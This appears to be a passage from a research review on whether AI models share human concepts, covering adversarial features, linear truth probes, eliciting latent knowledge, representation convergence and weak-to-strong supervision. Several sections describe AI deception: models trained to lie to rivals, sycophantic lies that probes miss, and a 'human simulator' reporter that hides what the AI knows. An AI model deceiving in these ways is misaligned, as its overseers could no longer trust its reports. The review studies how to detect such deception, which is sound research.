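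A network can also get human labels right by using patterns that are invisible to people. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, treat an image feature as a function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. With two categories, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the most damaging change $\delta$ that an adversary can make within a small limit:

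$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

They claim that ordinary photographs contain many features that meet the first condition but not the second. Standard training rewards a classifier for using these features because it rewards anything that predicts the label.

To test this, they took each training photograph, of a dog for example, and chose another category at random, such as "cat". They changed the pixels imperceptibly until a standard classifier classified the picture as a cat, then labelled it "cat". To a person, the new labels looked wrong. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, and 87.9% on a reduced version of ImageNet. Networks trained on the original pictures scored 95.3% and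 96.6%.

In a harder version, they gave every picture in a category the same wrong label, such as "cat" for every dog. A network that learned from the visible animal would then call every dog in the test a cat. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet, so the new networks must have learned a good deal from the invisible changes.

These patterns predict the labels people give, so a network that relies on them can agree with people on ordinary photographs. Its category stops matching the human one when something changes the pattern but not the visible object.

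Later work has disputed how general these features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges the claim that they are genuine features of the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial images that exploit predictive patterns from those that exploit blind spots in one network. These blind spots resemble the quirks that metamers reveal. People can sometimes make sense of adversarial images, too. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people predicted the label a computer would give such images, and did well above chance on most of them.

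Newer training methods haven't removed the problem. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) tested linear classifiers on the frozen representations of networks trained without labels. MoCoV3 was one of the more robust networks, yet adding a single fixed pattern to every picture reduced its linear classifiers' accuracy by 43%. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?* (2025) compared people with models including DINOv2 and OpenCLIP. The models responded to clearly visible contrasts much as people do, but their responses near the limit of human detection bore little resemblance to ours. They don't share the eye's bottlenecks, so they may still use patterns too faint for us to see.

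### A probe for the truth and a probe for human judgement

A probe can also make mistakes when there are no patterns that people can't see, because its labels record people's judgments, which are sometimes wrong.

Suppose cashiers label 10,000 banknotes as genuine or fake, and a linear probe could read from a model's representation either whether a note is genuine or whether a cashier would judge it genuine. These two properties agree on 98% of the labelled notes, but on only 60% of the unlabelled notes, which include much better forgeries.

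| Probe | Matches the labels | Right about the labelled notes | Right about the other notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the cashier's judgement | 100% | 98% | 60% |
| For whether the note is genuine | 98% | 100% | 100% |

Training favours the probe that best matches the labels. The probe for the cashier's judgement matches all of them, while the probe for the truth disagrees with 200. Testing on held-out notes doesn't help, because the cashiers labelled those too and the same probe scores higher again. With ten times as many labels, the probe for the truth would disagree with 2,000, and the evidence for the wrong probe would look even stronger.

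If experts corrected the 200 mistakes, the probe that tracks the truth would fit the labels better than the probe that tracks the cashiers' judgement, because the two would differ only on the notes the cashiers had misjudged. But correcting the mistakes requires someone who knows better than the cashiers. It is easier to leave out every note the cashiers might misjudge, but then both probes fit the labels equally well, because the truth and the cashiers' judgement agree on all the remaining notes.

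Training can still prefer the truth for another reason. Most methods penalise large weights, so they minimise something like

$$\text{average error on the labels} + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $w$ is the list of the probe's weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If "genuine" stands out strongly in the representation and "a cashier would accept it" is faint, reading the cashier's judgement takes much larger weights. The penalty can then outweigh the 2% of labels that the truth gets wrong. If the cashier's judgement is the more prominent property, the penalty makes matters worse. The labels alone don't reveal which of these situations holds.

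A linear probe is too simple to compute what a cashier would think, so it can find that judgement only if the model already represents it. Many models probably do. An image classifier trained on human labels has learned to predict human judgements, and representing what people believe would help a model trained on captions or other writing. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) offers some evidence from language models. A probe for what people in a past era believed pointed in an almost completely different direction from a probe for truth, so the models seem to encode the two separately. According to the paper, however, the truth probe may partly track how plausible a statement sounds.

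### Direct translators and human simulators

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) analyses the same ambiguity in an imagined security system. An AI guards a diamond in a vault by controlling many devices. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions and carries out the sequence whose predicted video people would rate best. Some sequences might let a robber take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. To predict that video correctly, the AI must also predict that the robber will tamper with the camera.

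The researchers therefore want to add a reporter, a part of the network that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, then use it on complicated ones.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts what the AI has worked out into human terms. For instance, if the AI keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator would check whether the diamond's location is inside the vault. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the predicted video and the actions. When the camera shows a fake picture, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

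If people label every training case correctly, the two reporters give the same answers in training, so the training score can't distinguish them. If people make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces them. The probe for the cashier's judgement scores higher for the same reason.

Rewarding some other property of the reporter's answers may not be enough to favour the direct translator. For example, a reporter that uses the AI's internal state should give answers that change when that state changes, but a human simulator can do this too. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a simulator that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations consistent with what a person can see. Its answers vary with the state, but they don't report what the AI knows. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating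 the AI's knowledge, this simulator is also simpler than the direct translator.

These are worst-case arguments about imagined systems. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for which they could find no counterexample, and they considered it unclear which reporter would result from training. Which one results is therefore an experimental question, at least for models researchers can train and test now.

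### Testing probes where their labels run out

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer questions correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name was "Bob". In one arithmetic task, a model with "Bob" in the prompt accepted a sum as correct if its first digit was one too high. They trained 96 of these quirky models, one for each pairing of eight starting models with 12 datasets.

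"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" trained probes only on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer always matched what the model was about to say. It then tested them on Bob's prompts, where the two differed, so the test showed which one the probes had learned to detect.

The researchers scored the probes by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a perfectly reversed one. They calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance each method closed. The best method, which used the model's representation of both possible answers, closed 89% of the gap. When they trained the probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest, it still closed 75%, with an AUC of 0.79.

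This is encouraging, because the probes usually tracked the truth even though the training labels didn't determine whether they would. Probes in the middle layers mostly tracked the correct answer, but those in later layers sometimes tracked the model's upcoming output. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommended using the earliest layer where a probe performs nearly as well as at its best layer. Their training labels were correct, so the experiment didn't include the human mistakes that can lead a probe to track human judgement instead of the truth.

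Newer studies have found failures in early layers too. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the probes were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", probes from layers 4 to 10 almost always ranked false statements above true ones, with an AUC near 0. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both simple and negated statements.

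This is probably because the early layers have not yet combined the fact with the word "not". A probe there can succeed on simple statements by checking whether the city and the country match, but that check gives the wrong answer when the statement is negated. Choosing the earliest good layer would probably have selected one of these layers. Probes trained on simple facts also became much less reliable when judging a statement took several steps of counting or arithmetic. Asking the model to assess correctness improved the probes' performance on other factual statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also tested probes on negations and suggested that success depends more on the language model than on the type of probe.

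In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe on each of five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, each probe had an AUC above 0.95 on its own kind and worked well on the other four. They then tested the probes on sycophantic lies, in which the model had changed its answer to match the opinion of a user who claimed expertise. They also tested them after telling the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against what the user expected. On both tests the probes did little better than guessing, with an AUC of about 0.55.

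A probe trained on all the kinds of example together performed well on every one of them, so the model's representation contained a general distinction between honest and dishonest answers. Labels from ordinary statements had not been enough to find it. Training a model as a chat assistant seems to make the distinction harder to find. Probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUC of 0.74 in the original 70-billion-parameter model and 0.62 in its chat version.

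Ying and colleagues predicted how well a probe would transfer from one kind of example to another by comparing its direction with that of a second probe trained on the new kind. Their measure gave more weight to the directions in which the test data varied most, and it explained 98% of the variation in performance. But training the second probe requires labels for the new kind of example, so the measure can't predict how well a probe will work on cases that nobody has labelled.

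*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives a clear example of this ambiguity. A language model sees a secret number, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally but give the opposite answer to a rival. With an ally, the true number and the answer the game calls for are always the same, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. A probe trained only on conversations with allies therefore receives the same labels whichever of the two it is supposed to detect.

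In conversations with rivals, the truth and the prescribed answer are always opposites, so if a probe trained on ally conversations has an AUC of $a$ for the truth, its AUC for the prescribed answer must be $1-a$. In versions of Gemma-2-9B that reinforcement learning had taught to deceive every rival, the probe's AUC for the truth at the last layer was 0.006. Probes that Jayabahu trained on conversations with both allies and rivals had an AUC of 1.000 on the same rival conversations, so the low AUC does not mean that the models had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

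The second kind of probe also had about twice as many training examples, so separating the two labels may not account for the whole improvement. The prompt stated the secret number, so the probe may have been reading a copy of it rather than a belief the model had formed. Neither point affects the aliasing. In another test, two probes were both perfect on new conversations with allies, but with rivals one had an AUC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

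| Study | Training examples | Test examples | AUC on the test | AUC with labels like the test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallen and colleagues | Easy questions, truthful model | Hard questions, untruthful model | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Poulis and colleagues | Simple statements | Negated statements, early layers | About 0 | Close to 1 in early to middle layers |
| Ying and colleagues | Ordinary kinds of truth | Sycophantic lies | About 0.55 | High |
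| Jayabahu | Conversations with allies | Conversations with rivals | 0.006 | 1.000 |

In all four studies, the distinction people wanted was decodable in the new setting. The failures happened because labels from the old setting picked out a different distinction. These results are more encouraging about the survival of human concepts than about supervision. Reading a different layer sometimes avoided the failure, but the unreliable layers were late in the studies by Mallen and colleagues and by Jayabahu, and early in the study by Poulis and colleagues. It is therefore hard to know which layer to trust without correct labels from the new setting. Ying and colleagues got accurate probes by including such labels in the training, as did Jayabahu.

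Smaller shifts can also matter, and it is hard to predict which ones will. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes for correct answers to medical questions mostly kept working when the style of language changed, but failed between two collections of exam questions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes perform worse when applied to much longer inputs or multi-turn conversations.

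### Failures that shared perception would not prevent

Only some of these failures come from differences between how models and people see. If a model used exactly the same image features as people, its metamers would look right to them, and it couldn't rely on patterns too faint for them to see. Training methods that make vision more human-like, such as adversarial training, therefore address these two failures, although they have only partly removed them so far.

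The cashiers' labels would be just as ambiguous for such a model. It could see the same banknote as the cashier but know more about how forgers work, and the probe for the cashier's judgement would still match more of the labels. In the vault, the AI and the person could interpret the video the same way, but only the AI would understand what the actions had done to the camera. In Jayabahu's game, everything the probe needed was in plain text, so differences in perception can't explain why it failed.

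We therefore learn little about this second problem from measuring how vision models diverge from people, though the measurements may still be relevant to how serious it becomes. A model that uses unfamiliar features has more distinctions available that happen to fit the same labels, such as differences in hospital practices, which probably helped networks recognise race in X-rays. Giving the model human features would remove some of these alternatives, but it could still learn the category "what a person would say", which fits the labels best.

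The most direct way to distinguish a category that matches people's judgments from one that matches the truth is to use examples where the two differ and someone knows the right answer. People can create such examples when they control the facts, for instance by having an expert forge banknotes and showing them to cashiers who don't know where they came from. They can also use old cases that experts misjudged and later corrected. Neither approach provides labels for questions nobody can yet answer, so a probe for such a question has to generalise correctly from cases people could check.

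## If models converge on one another, are they converging on human concepts?

Researchers have reported that separately trained models represent the same inputs more similarly as they become more capable, yet on some measures the most accurate image classifiers resemble people less than weaker ones do. Both findings could be true if capable models are converging on concepts that people lack, which would make the models harder for people to supervise. Alternatively, the models could be converging on concepts that people also have, while differing from people and from one another in the rest of what they represent.

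### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality, even when some take in images and others text. A photograph of an apple on a table and the words "an apple on a table" both come from the same scene, so good models of photographs and of text should represent that scene in similar ways. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Huh and colleagues expect larger models, more data and more varied tasks to drive the convergence.

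Even if they are right, the shared model of reality need not be the human one. Comparing models with each other can't settle that.

The comparison itself takes some care. One model may describe an input with 768 numbers and another with 4,096, and the first number in one has nothing to do with the first number in the other. Huh and colleagues therefore compared neighbours. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, and found the $k$ items closest to each item in each model's representation. Mutual nearest-neighbour similarity is the average share of neighbours that two models have in common:

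$$\text{mKNN} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

Here $N_k^A(i)$ is the set of item $i$'s neighbours in model $A$, and $n$ is the number of items. With $k = 10$, a score of 0.4 means the models share, on average, four of each item's ten neighbours. Two unrelated models would score $k/(n-1)$, or about 0.01. Huh and colleagues found that better language models shared more neighbours with vision models.

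### How much similarity is left after a correction for chance

Other measures had shown a similar rise, but *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found two reasons why bigger models score higher even when they have nothing in common.

The first is width, the number of values in a representation. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure, compares all the pairwise similarities among the inputs at once. When a model describes 1,024 inputs with several thousand numbers each, some of those numbers will line up with an unrelated model's by accident. For two independent random representations of widths $d_x$ and $d_y$, the expected size of the accidental overlap, before CKA rescales it, is

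$$\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

After rescaling, the score that unrelated models get by chance grows roughly in proportion to width divided by the number of inputs. Neighbour overlap largely avoids this problem because its chance level depends on $k$, not width.

Depth also inflates scores, because researchers report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other. As in the comparisons with brains, deeper models offer more layers to choose from. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and two 40-layer models have 1,600.

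To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each picture had a random partner, then repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. Many repetitions give a threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

Suppose a large model scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50, and a small one scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25. Both have a calibrated score of 0.20, even though the raw scores make the large model look much better aligned.

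Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and checked how closely each measure tracked the language models' ability.

| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with ability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | All pairwise similarities | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall shape, after rotating one representation to fit the other | 0.89 | 0.39 |
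| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which items are close together | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on local neighbourhoods but not on one overall geometry. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student. A correlation of 0.45 is not negligible, but the calibrated CKA scores showed no systematic rise with model size. Even among close neighbours, the models agreed on which items were near each other but not on how near.

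### Who is near whom, and how near

Unlike neighbour overlap, the measures that lost their trend cover the whole collection and depend on numerical distances or similarities. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated these two differences using the same 204 pairs of models.

To compare large-scale structure without comparing distances directly, they built a minimum spanning tree for each model. This tree connects all 1,024 items with 1,023 links, keeping the total length as short as possible. They then counted the links that each pair of models shared. After calibration, this overlap also rose with model ability and was significant for every pair.

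They then made the test stricter by giving each shared link, or shared pair of neighbours, a weight that falls when the two models disagree about its length:

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_A - \log D_B|}{t}\right)$$

$D_A$ and $D_B$ are the two lengths, rescaled to make the models comparable, and a smaller $t$ makes the test stricter. With $t = 0.1$, a 10% difference in length cuts the weight to 0.39. Average alignment at that setting fell to 39% of its original value for neighbours and 35% for the tree. Some fall was inevitable, since the weights can only lower the score, but the advantage of more capable models also shrank at both scales as the test became stricter. Comparisons of video models with language models showed the same pattern.

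You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. The spanning tree is weak evidence for this, because it always links each item to its nearest neighbour. At least half of its links are therefore nearest-neighbour links, which helps explain why the two measures correlated at 0.97 across pairs of models. The contrast between relations and distances doesn't have this problem, and it agrees with what Gröger et al. found by other means.

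Researchers also seem able to match different people's brain responses to the same photograph reliably, even when the distances between responses don't match exactly. In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) learned a separate representation of each of eight people's fMRI responses to photographs, then rotated one person's representation to fit another's. On average, their first attempt to match a photograph across two people, from 515 candidates, was correct 78% of the time. Yet the two people's full sets of pairwise distances correlated at only 0.63. Some of this mismatch is measurement noise, since the distances from a single person's repeated viewings correlated at 0.53. Imperfect agreement on distances is a poor reason to think that two observers recognise different things.

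### What a category label needs

A category label depends much more on which items are close together than on exact distances. Suppose that in one model a photograph of a dog lies at distance 1 from a photograph of another dog, 3 from one of a wolf and 4 from one of a chair. In a second model the distances are 1, 2 and 40. The chair is ten times as far away in the second model, but the nearest neighbour is the other dog in both, so giving the first photograph its nearest neighbour's label yields "dog" in either model.

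Two models don't need to share nearest neighbours for a concept to be easy to recover from both. One could place a photograph of a terrier closest to ten other terriers, and another could place it closest to ten dogs on beaches. Their neighbour overlap for that photograph would be zero, yet "dog" would be easy to recover from either model. Shared neighbours also don't guarantee that a linear probe will work. If the dogs formed a ring around the wolves, every dog's nearest neighbours could be dogs, but no straight boundary would separate the two kinds. Neighbour overlap is therefore indirect evidence about whether a probe will work, though it is more relevant than agreement on distances.

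The overlap between vision and language models is also small. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) report a score of 0.135 for the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA on the original 1,024 items. The two models share between one and two neighbours in ten, which is well above chance but far from a shared representation of the world.

Koepke and colleagues also question whether these neighbourhoods are local. Among 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours make up about 1% of the collection, and they may be only loosely related to it because nothing closer is available. When the researchers searched for neighbours among 15 million items, the score fell to 0.008. Given a picture of a car, a vision model might now find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. When the researchers instead counted the nearest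 1% of the collection as neighbours, agreement stayed stable as the collection grew.

Pairs of models that take the same kind of input scored much higher, between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged collections. Vision models therefore share fine detail with other vision models that they don't share with language models. Longer captions for ImageNet photographs helped only up to around 100 to 250 words, although the captions tested ran up to 500 words. When Koepke and colleagues averaged the photographs in each category and compared only the relations between categories, vision and language models correlated at 0.79, against 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models.

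They present these results as evidence against the Platonic hypothesis, and the results do count against full convergence. But the results are more encouraging for human-labelable concepts, because the remaining agreement is about what broad kind of thing a picture shows, which is roughly what a label such as "dog" or "car" records. The results give less reason to expect agreement on finer concepts.

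It is also unclear whether the convergence is continuing. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent models that do better on reasoning and knowledge tests are no longer more similar to DINOv2. The old trend partly continued on two tests of ordinary language prediction and common sense.

### What vision models have in common

Language models learn from human writing, so it would be surprising if they shared nothing with people. Vision models are a better test, but the neighbour scores don't show what those models agree about. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Roth and colleagues broke the representations of 162 vision models into parts, then asked people what each part seemed to be about.

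They used 12 photographs of each of the 1,854 kinds of object in THINGS, the collection behind the odd-one-out task. For each model, they took the representation just before the output and calculated how similar it made every pair of photographs. This gives a large table of similarities, $S$, which they approximated as

$$S \approx W W^{\top}$$

The matrix $W$ has a row for each photograph and a column for each of the 50 dimensions. As in the comparison of VGG-16 with people, no score is negative, and photographs that score highly on the same dimensions count as similar.

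Since every dimension is a list of scores for the same photographs, researchers can compare dimensions across models that have nothing else in common. The team paired each of one model's 50 dimensions with a different dimension in another model, choosing the pairing with the best overall match. For a dimension $w$ and its partner $w'$, the match is

$$\cos^2(w,w') = \frac{(w^{\top}w')^2}{\lVert w\rVert^2\,\lVert w'\rVert^2}$$

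They corrected each match for chance by shuffling the photographs, much as Gröger and colleagues shuffled captions. A dimension's universality is the average of its corrected matches over the other 161 models, and would be 1 if the dimension recurred exactly in every model.

The dimensions' scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, well short of 1. Part of the shortfall comes from the method, because repeating the decomposition on a single model reproduced its dimensions with a median score of only 0.84. Most models had some dimensions that recurred widely and others that hardly recurred at all.

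To find out what the dimensions contained, Mahner, Roth and colleagues grouped the 8,100 dimensions by similarity and chose 1,059 representatives. People recruited online saw the 64 highest-scoring photographs for a dimension, with at most one photograph of each kind of object. They judged whether the photographs shared a concept, a visual property such as colour or texture, both, or neither.

Most raters found no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% had a conceptual theme, alone or combined with a visual one. The share of purely visual dimensions hardly changed with universality.

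Individual ratings were noisy: a typical rater agreed with the majority on about two-thirds of dimensions. But the researchers found the same pattern without raters. Measures based on the meanings of the objects' names predicted scores on universal dimensions much better than scores on model-specific ones, while measures of brightness, colour and edges showed no such difference. The kind of object in a photograph also accounted for about 78% of the variation in scores on the most universal tenth of dimensions, compared with about 29% on the least universal tenth.

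If models are converging on alien concepts, many models should share dimensions that people can't name. Very few dimensions in these results fit that description. But top-scoring photographs can mislead raters, as happened with the "animal" dimension in VGG-16 that also covered cages. Some shared dimensions may therefore have less familiar boundaries than their labels suggest.

### Do the shared parts resemble human perception?

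If universal dimensions correspond to human concepts, they should also predict how people compare objects. Mahner, Roth and colleagues split each model's dimensions into a more universal half and a more model-specific half, then tested how well each predicted people's choices in the odd-one-out task. The universal half predicted 42% of choices correctly and the model-specific half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. All 50 dimensions together predicted about 44%, so the model-specific half added little. The universal half also predicted the activity of monkey IT neurons better than the model-specific half did.

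An accuracy of 42% is still far below the roughly 67% an ideal predictor could reach. The universal dimensions are closer to human judgement than the other dimensions, but they don't reproduce how people arrange objects.

AligNet, the retraining method based on human similarity judgements, made eight of nine models more similar to the other vision models. This is also some evidence that human judgements and the models' common dimensions reflect the same structure.

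Agreement between models does not by itself show that they have human concepts. The researchers also tested untrained networks with random weights. These shared dimensions with one another about as strongly as trained networks did, because they processed the same photographs in similar ways. But their dimensions had almost nothing in common with those of trained networks, and the untrained networks were much worse at predicting both human choices and neural activity.

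Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, reached similar conclusions using a different method. They examined more than 200,000 dimensions from many layers of networks that differed in their random starting weights, architecture or training task. They scored each dimension on how well it could be predicted from other networks and from the fMRI responses of eight people. Most dimensions scored near zero on both. The few that other networks strongly shared were also the most closely related to brain activity. Keeping only the most universal dimensions, fewer than ten of them, had little effect on a network's overall similarity to the brain.

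The researchers trained 20 copies of the same network on the same photographs and the same task, changing only the random starting weights. Most dimensions were still specific to one copy. Many of the differences between models must therefore come from accidents of training or from the starting weights, rather than from something a better model has learned and a worse one hasn't. One network's metamers, which other networks usually fail to recognise, also support this conclusion.

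### How models can agree with each other and diverge from people

Both trends can hold if they concern different parts of the representation. On this account, the part that vision models share is largely conceptual, and the part specific to each model is mostly visual details and patterns that people can't interpret. For example, a classifier can share an "animal" dimension with other models and with people, but still rely on its own mixture of textures, backgrounds and other cues to classify a photograph.

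Mahner, Roth and colleagues removed each dimension of a model's representation in turn and measured how much worse the remaining dimensions reproduced the model's similarities. Universal dimensions mattered no more than model-specific ones, with a typical correlation of 0.08 between universality and importance. A model can therefore score as quite unlike people on a measure of the whole representation, even if it shares many of their concepts and a probe could read them.

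This account best fits the layers near a model's output. Models also shared many dimensions near the input, but raters described only 3% of the dimensions they saw there as purely conceptual. Chen and Bonner found that some shared dimensions captured simple image statistics and others captured meaning. Models converge on low-level visual properties in early layers and on concepts in later ones.

The account does less to explain why resemblance to people falls among the most accurate classifiers. If the part of the representation unique to each model grew as models improved, universality should fall with accuracy. But across the 101 models with reported ImageNet scores, the rank correlation between accuracy and universality was $-0.04$, and larger models were neither more nor less universal. This is some reassurance, since it gives no sign that models lose shared concepts as they become more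 accurate. However, the 162 models include none of the EVA family, which outperformed the human panel on ImageNet, so the result is little evidence about the most accurate models. The idea that classifiers diverge from people in their unshared dimensions is plausible but untested, because no one has compared universality with feature-importance maps in the same networks.

### Would models converge on the same things without human choices?

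Models may share human concepts because those concepts reflect how the world is organised, or because people chose what the models would learn. The second explanation is hard to rule out.

Human labels can't fully explain the convergence. Some models in the study learned from photographs without labels or captions, and they were not clearly less universal than the others. In one controlled comparison, vision transformers trained on pictures alone scored slightly higher than those trained on the same pictures with captions, though the difference was not significant. But photographs also reflect human choices. People photograph things that interest them and usually put the object in the middle. Researchers built ImageNet by collecting photographs for a list of named categories, so a network trained on those photographs can learn some of the categories without labels.

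Training on narrower material seems to reduce how much a model shares with other models. Four networks had the same design and training method, but one was trained on faces, one on scenes, and two on different broad collections of objects. The network trained on faces had a universality of 0.056, while those trained on objects scored just over 0.10. The datasets also differed in size, so variety may not be the only cause.

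The universality score also depends on which models the researchers happened to include, because it measures how common a dimension is among them. At least 64 of the 162 were trained to sort photographs into ImageNet's standard 1,000 categories. A dimension that such classifiers find useful will therefore look universal even if few other kinds of model would have it. The scores held up well when the researchers used random subsets of models or left out whole classes of architecture, but neither check removed all the ImageNet-trained models at once.

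The choice of test photographs also favours human concepts. THINGS covers everyday objects, so a dimension that sorts its photographs consistently is likely to follow categories people can name. The ranking of models changed little when the team used a second collection, but it also showed everyday objects, this time in cluttered rooms and at odd angles. Chen and Bonner used photographs of ordinary scenes. A shared concept about the grain of a medical scan, for example, might produce no recognisable pattern in any of these collections.

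People also decide which models exist, since they train networks for tasks they want done and publish the ones that work. Mahner, Roth and colleagues acknowledge that their collection may not represent all possible ways of seeing. It includes 25 networks with the same design and training photographs but different tasks, such as recognising objects, estimating depth and removing noise from an image. All had low universality, but those trained to recognise objects or scenes shared the most with other models, and the one trained to remove noise shared the least. A probe might still find the concept "dog" in the noise-removing network, but the pattern suggests that models share everyday concepts partly because so many of them are trained for tasks in which those concepts are useful.

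## Does weak-to-strong supervision need the strong model to see as people do?

If a strong model reproduced every label its weak supervisor would give, it would be exactly as accurate as the supervisor. Weak-to-strong supervision therefore works only if the strong model, usually called the student, disagrees with the supervisor, mostly where the supervisor is wrong. Using different image features from the supervisor can be a good source of such disagreement. The method works poorly when the student lacks the concept the labels describe, because it then has nothing better to replace the supervisor's mistakes with.

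### How much of its ability a student recovers

Burns and colleagues measured success by performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}$$

The ceiling is the accuracy the same student reaches when it trains on correct labels. A PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones, 0 means the student matched its supervisor, and a negative PGR means it did worse than its supervisor.

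Most of their experiments used language models, whose training text probably included questions like the test questions. To see whether the method also works without such exposure, they ran a small experiment on photographs. The supervisor was AlexNet, and the students were two networks pretrained with DINO, a method that trains on unlabelled images. AlexNet labelled 40,000 ImageNet photographs, more than two in five of them incorrectly. The researchers froze each student, trained a linear probe on its representations to predict AlexNet's labels, and tested the probe against the correct labels of 10,000 other photographs.

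| Student | AlexNet's accuracy | Student with AlexNet's labels | Student with correct labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

The ResNet-50 gained 4.1 percentage points out of a possible 7.1. The ViT-B/8, a vision transformer, gained 7.6 out of 18.3, so it ended up more accurate but with a lower PGR. PGR measures the share of the possible gain that the labels produced, and a more capable student has a larger possible gain.

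Training the probe left the students' representations unchanged, so the improvement over AlexNet must come from distinctions that DINO had learned without labels. The improvement occurred even though AlexNet and a DINO transformer differ in design and training. But AlexNet had learned from human labels for the same 1,000 categories used in the test. Its labels had many errors, but they used human categories that the students' representations already separated fairly well. The experiment shows that a student can overcome mistakes about categories it shares with the supervisor. It doesn't test what happens when the student's categories are different.

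PGR varied widely on other tasks. On standard language tasks, it was often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. For predicting which of several chatbot replies people preferred, it was usually around 10%.

### Mistakes that a student corrects and mistakes that it copies

Two supervisors with the same accuracy can teach a student very different things. Suppose each labels photographs of dogs and wolves with 80% accuracy. One makes its mistakes at random, so most of its labels are right for every kind of photograph, and a student that learns the general pattern will score well above 80%. The other's only mistake is to label every dog in snow a wolf. If the student's representation contains "snow", the student can fit these labels perfectly by learning the same mistake, and training rewards it for doing so.

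Burns and colleagues tested this with a language model's representations of science questions. The supervisors were linear probes that used only the first $k$ numbers in each representation. The student's probe used all of them, so it could reproduce any supervisor's answers. The student was hardly more accurate than its supervisors. When the researchers instead trained it on correct labels, with enough flipped at random to match the supervisors' accuracy, it was much more accurate than those labels. When they added random errors to one supervisor's labels, the student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

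They also added to each question a sentence stating the supervisor's answer, which made that answer trivially easy for a full language model to copy. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

In their ordinary experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, probably because pretraining had not taught them to predict a small model's mistakes. Human mistakes may be easier to copy, because a model trained on human writing could learn to predict the human label instead of the right one, as the human simulator does. In this respect, a student that represents human perception very well is at a disadvantage, because it can easily reproduce human errors.

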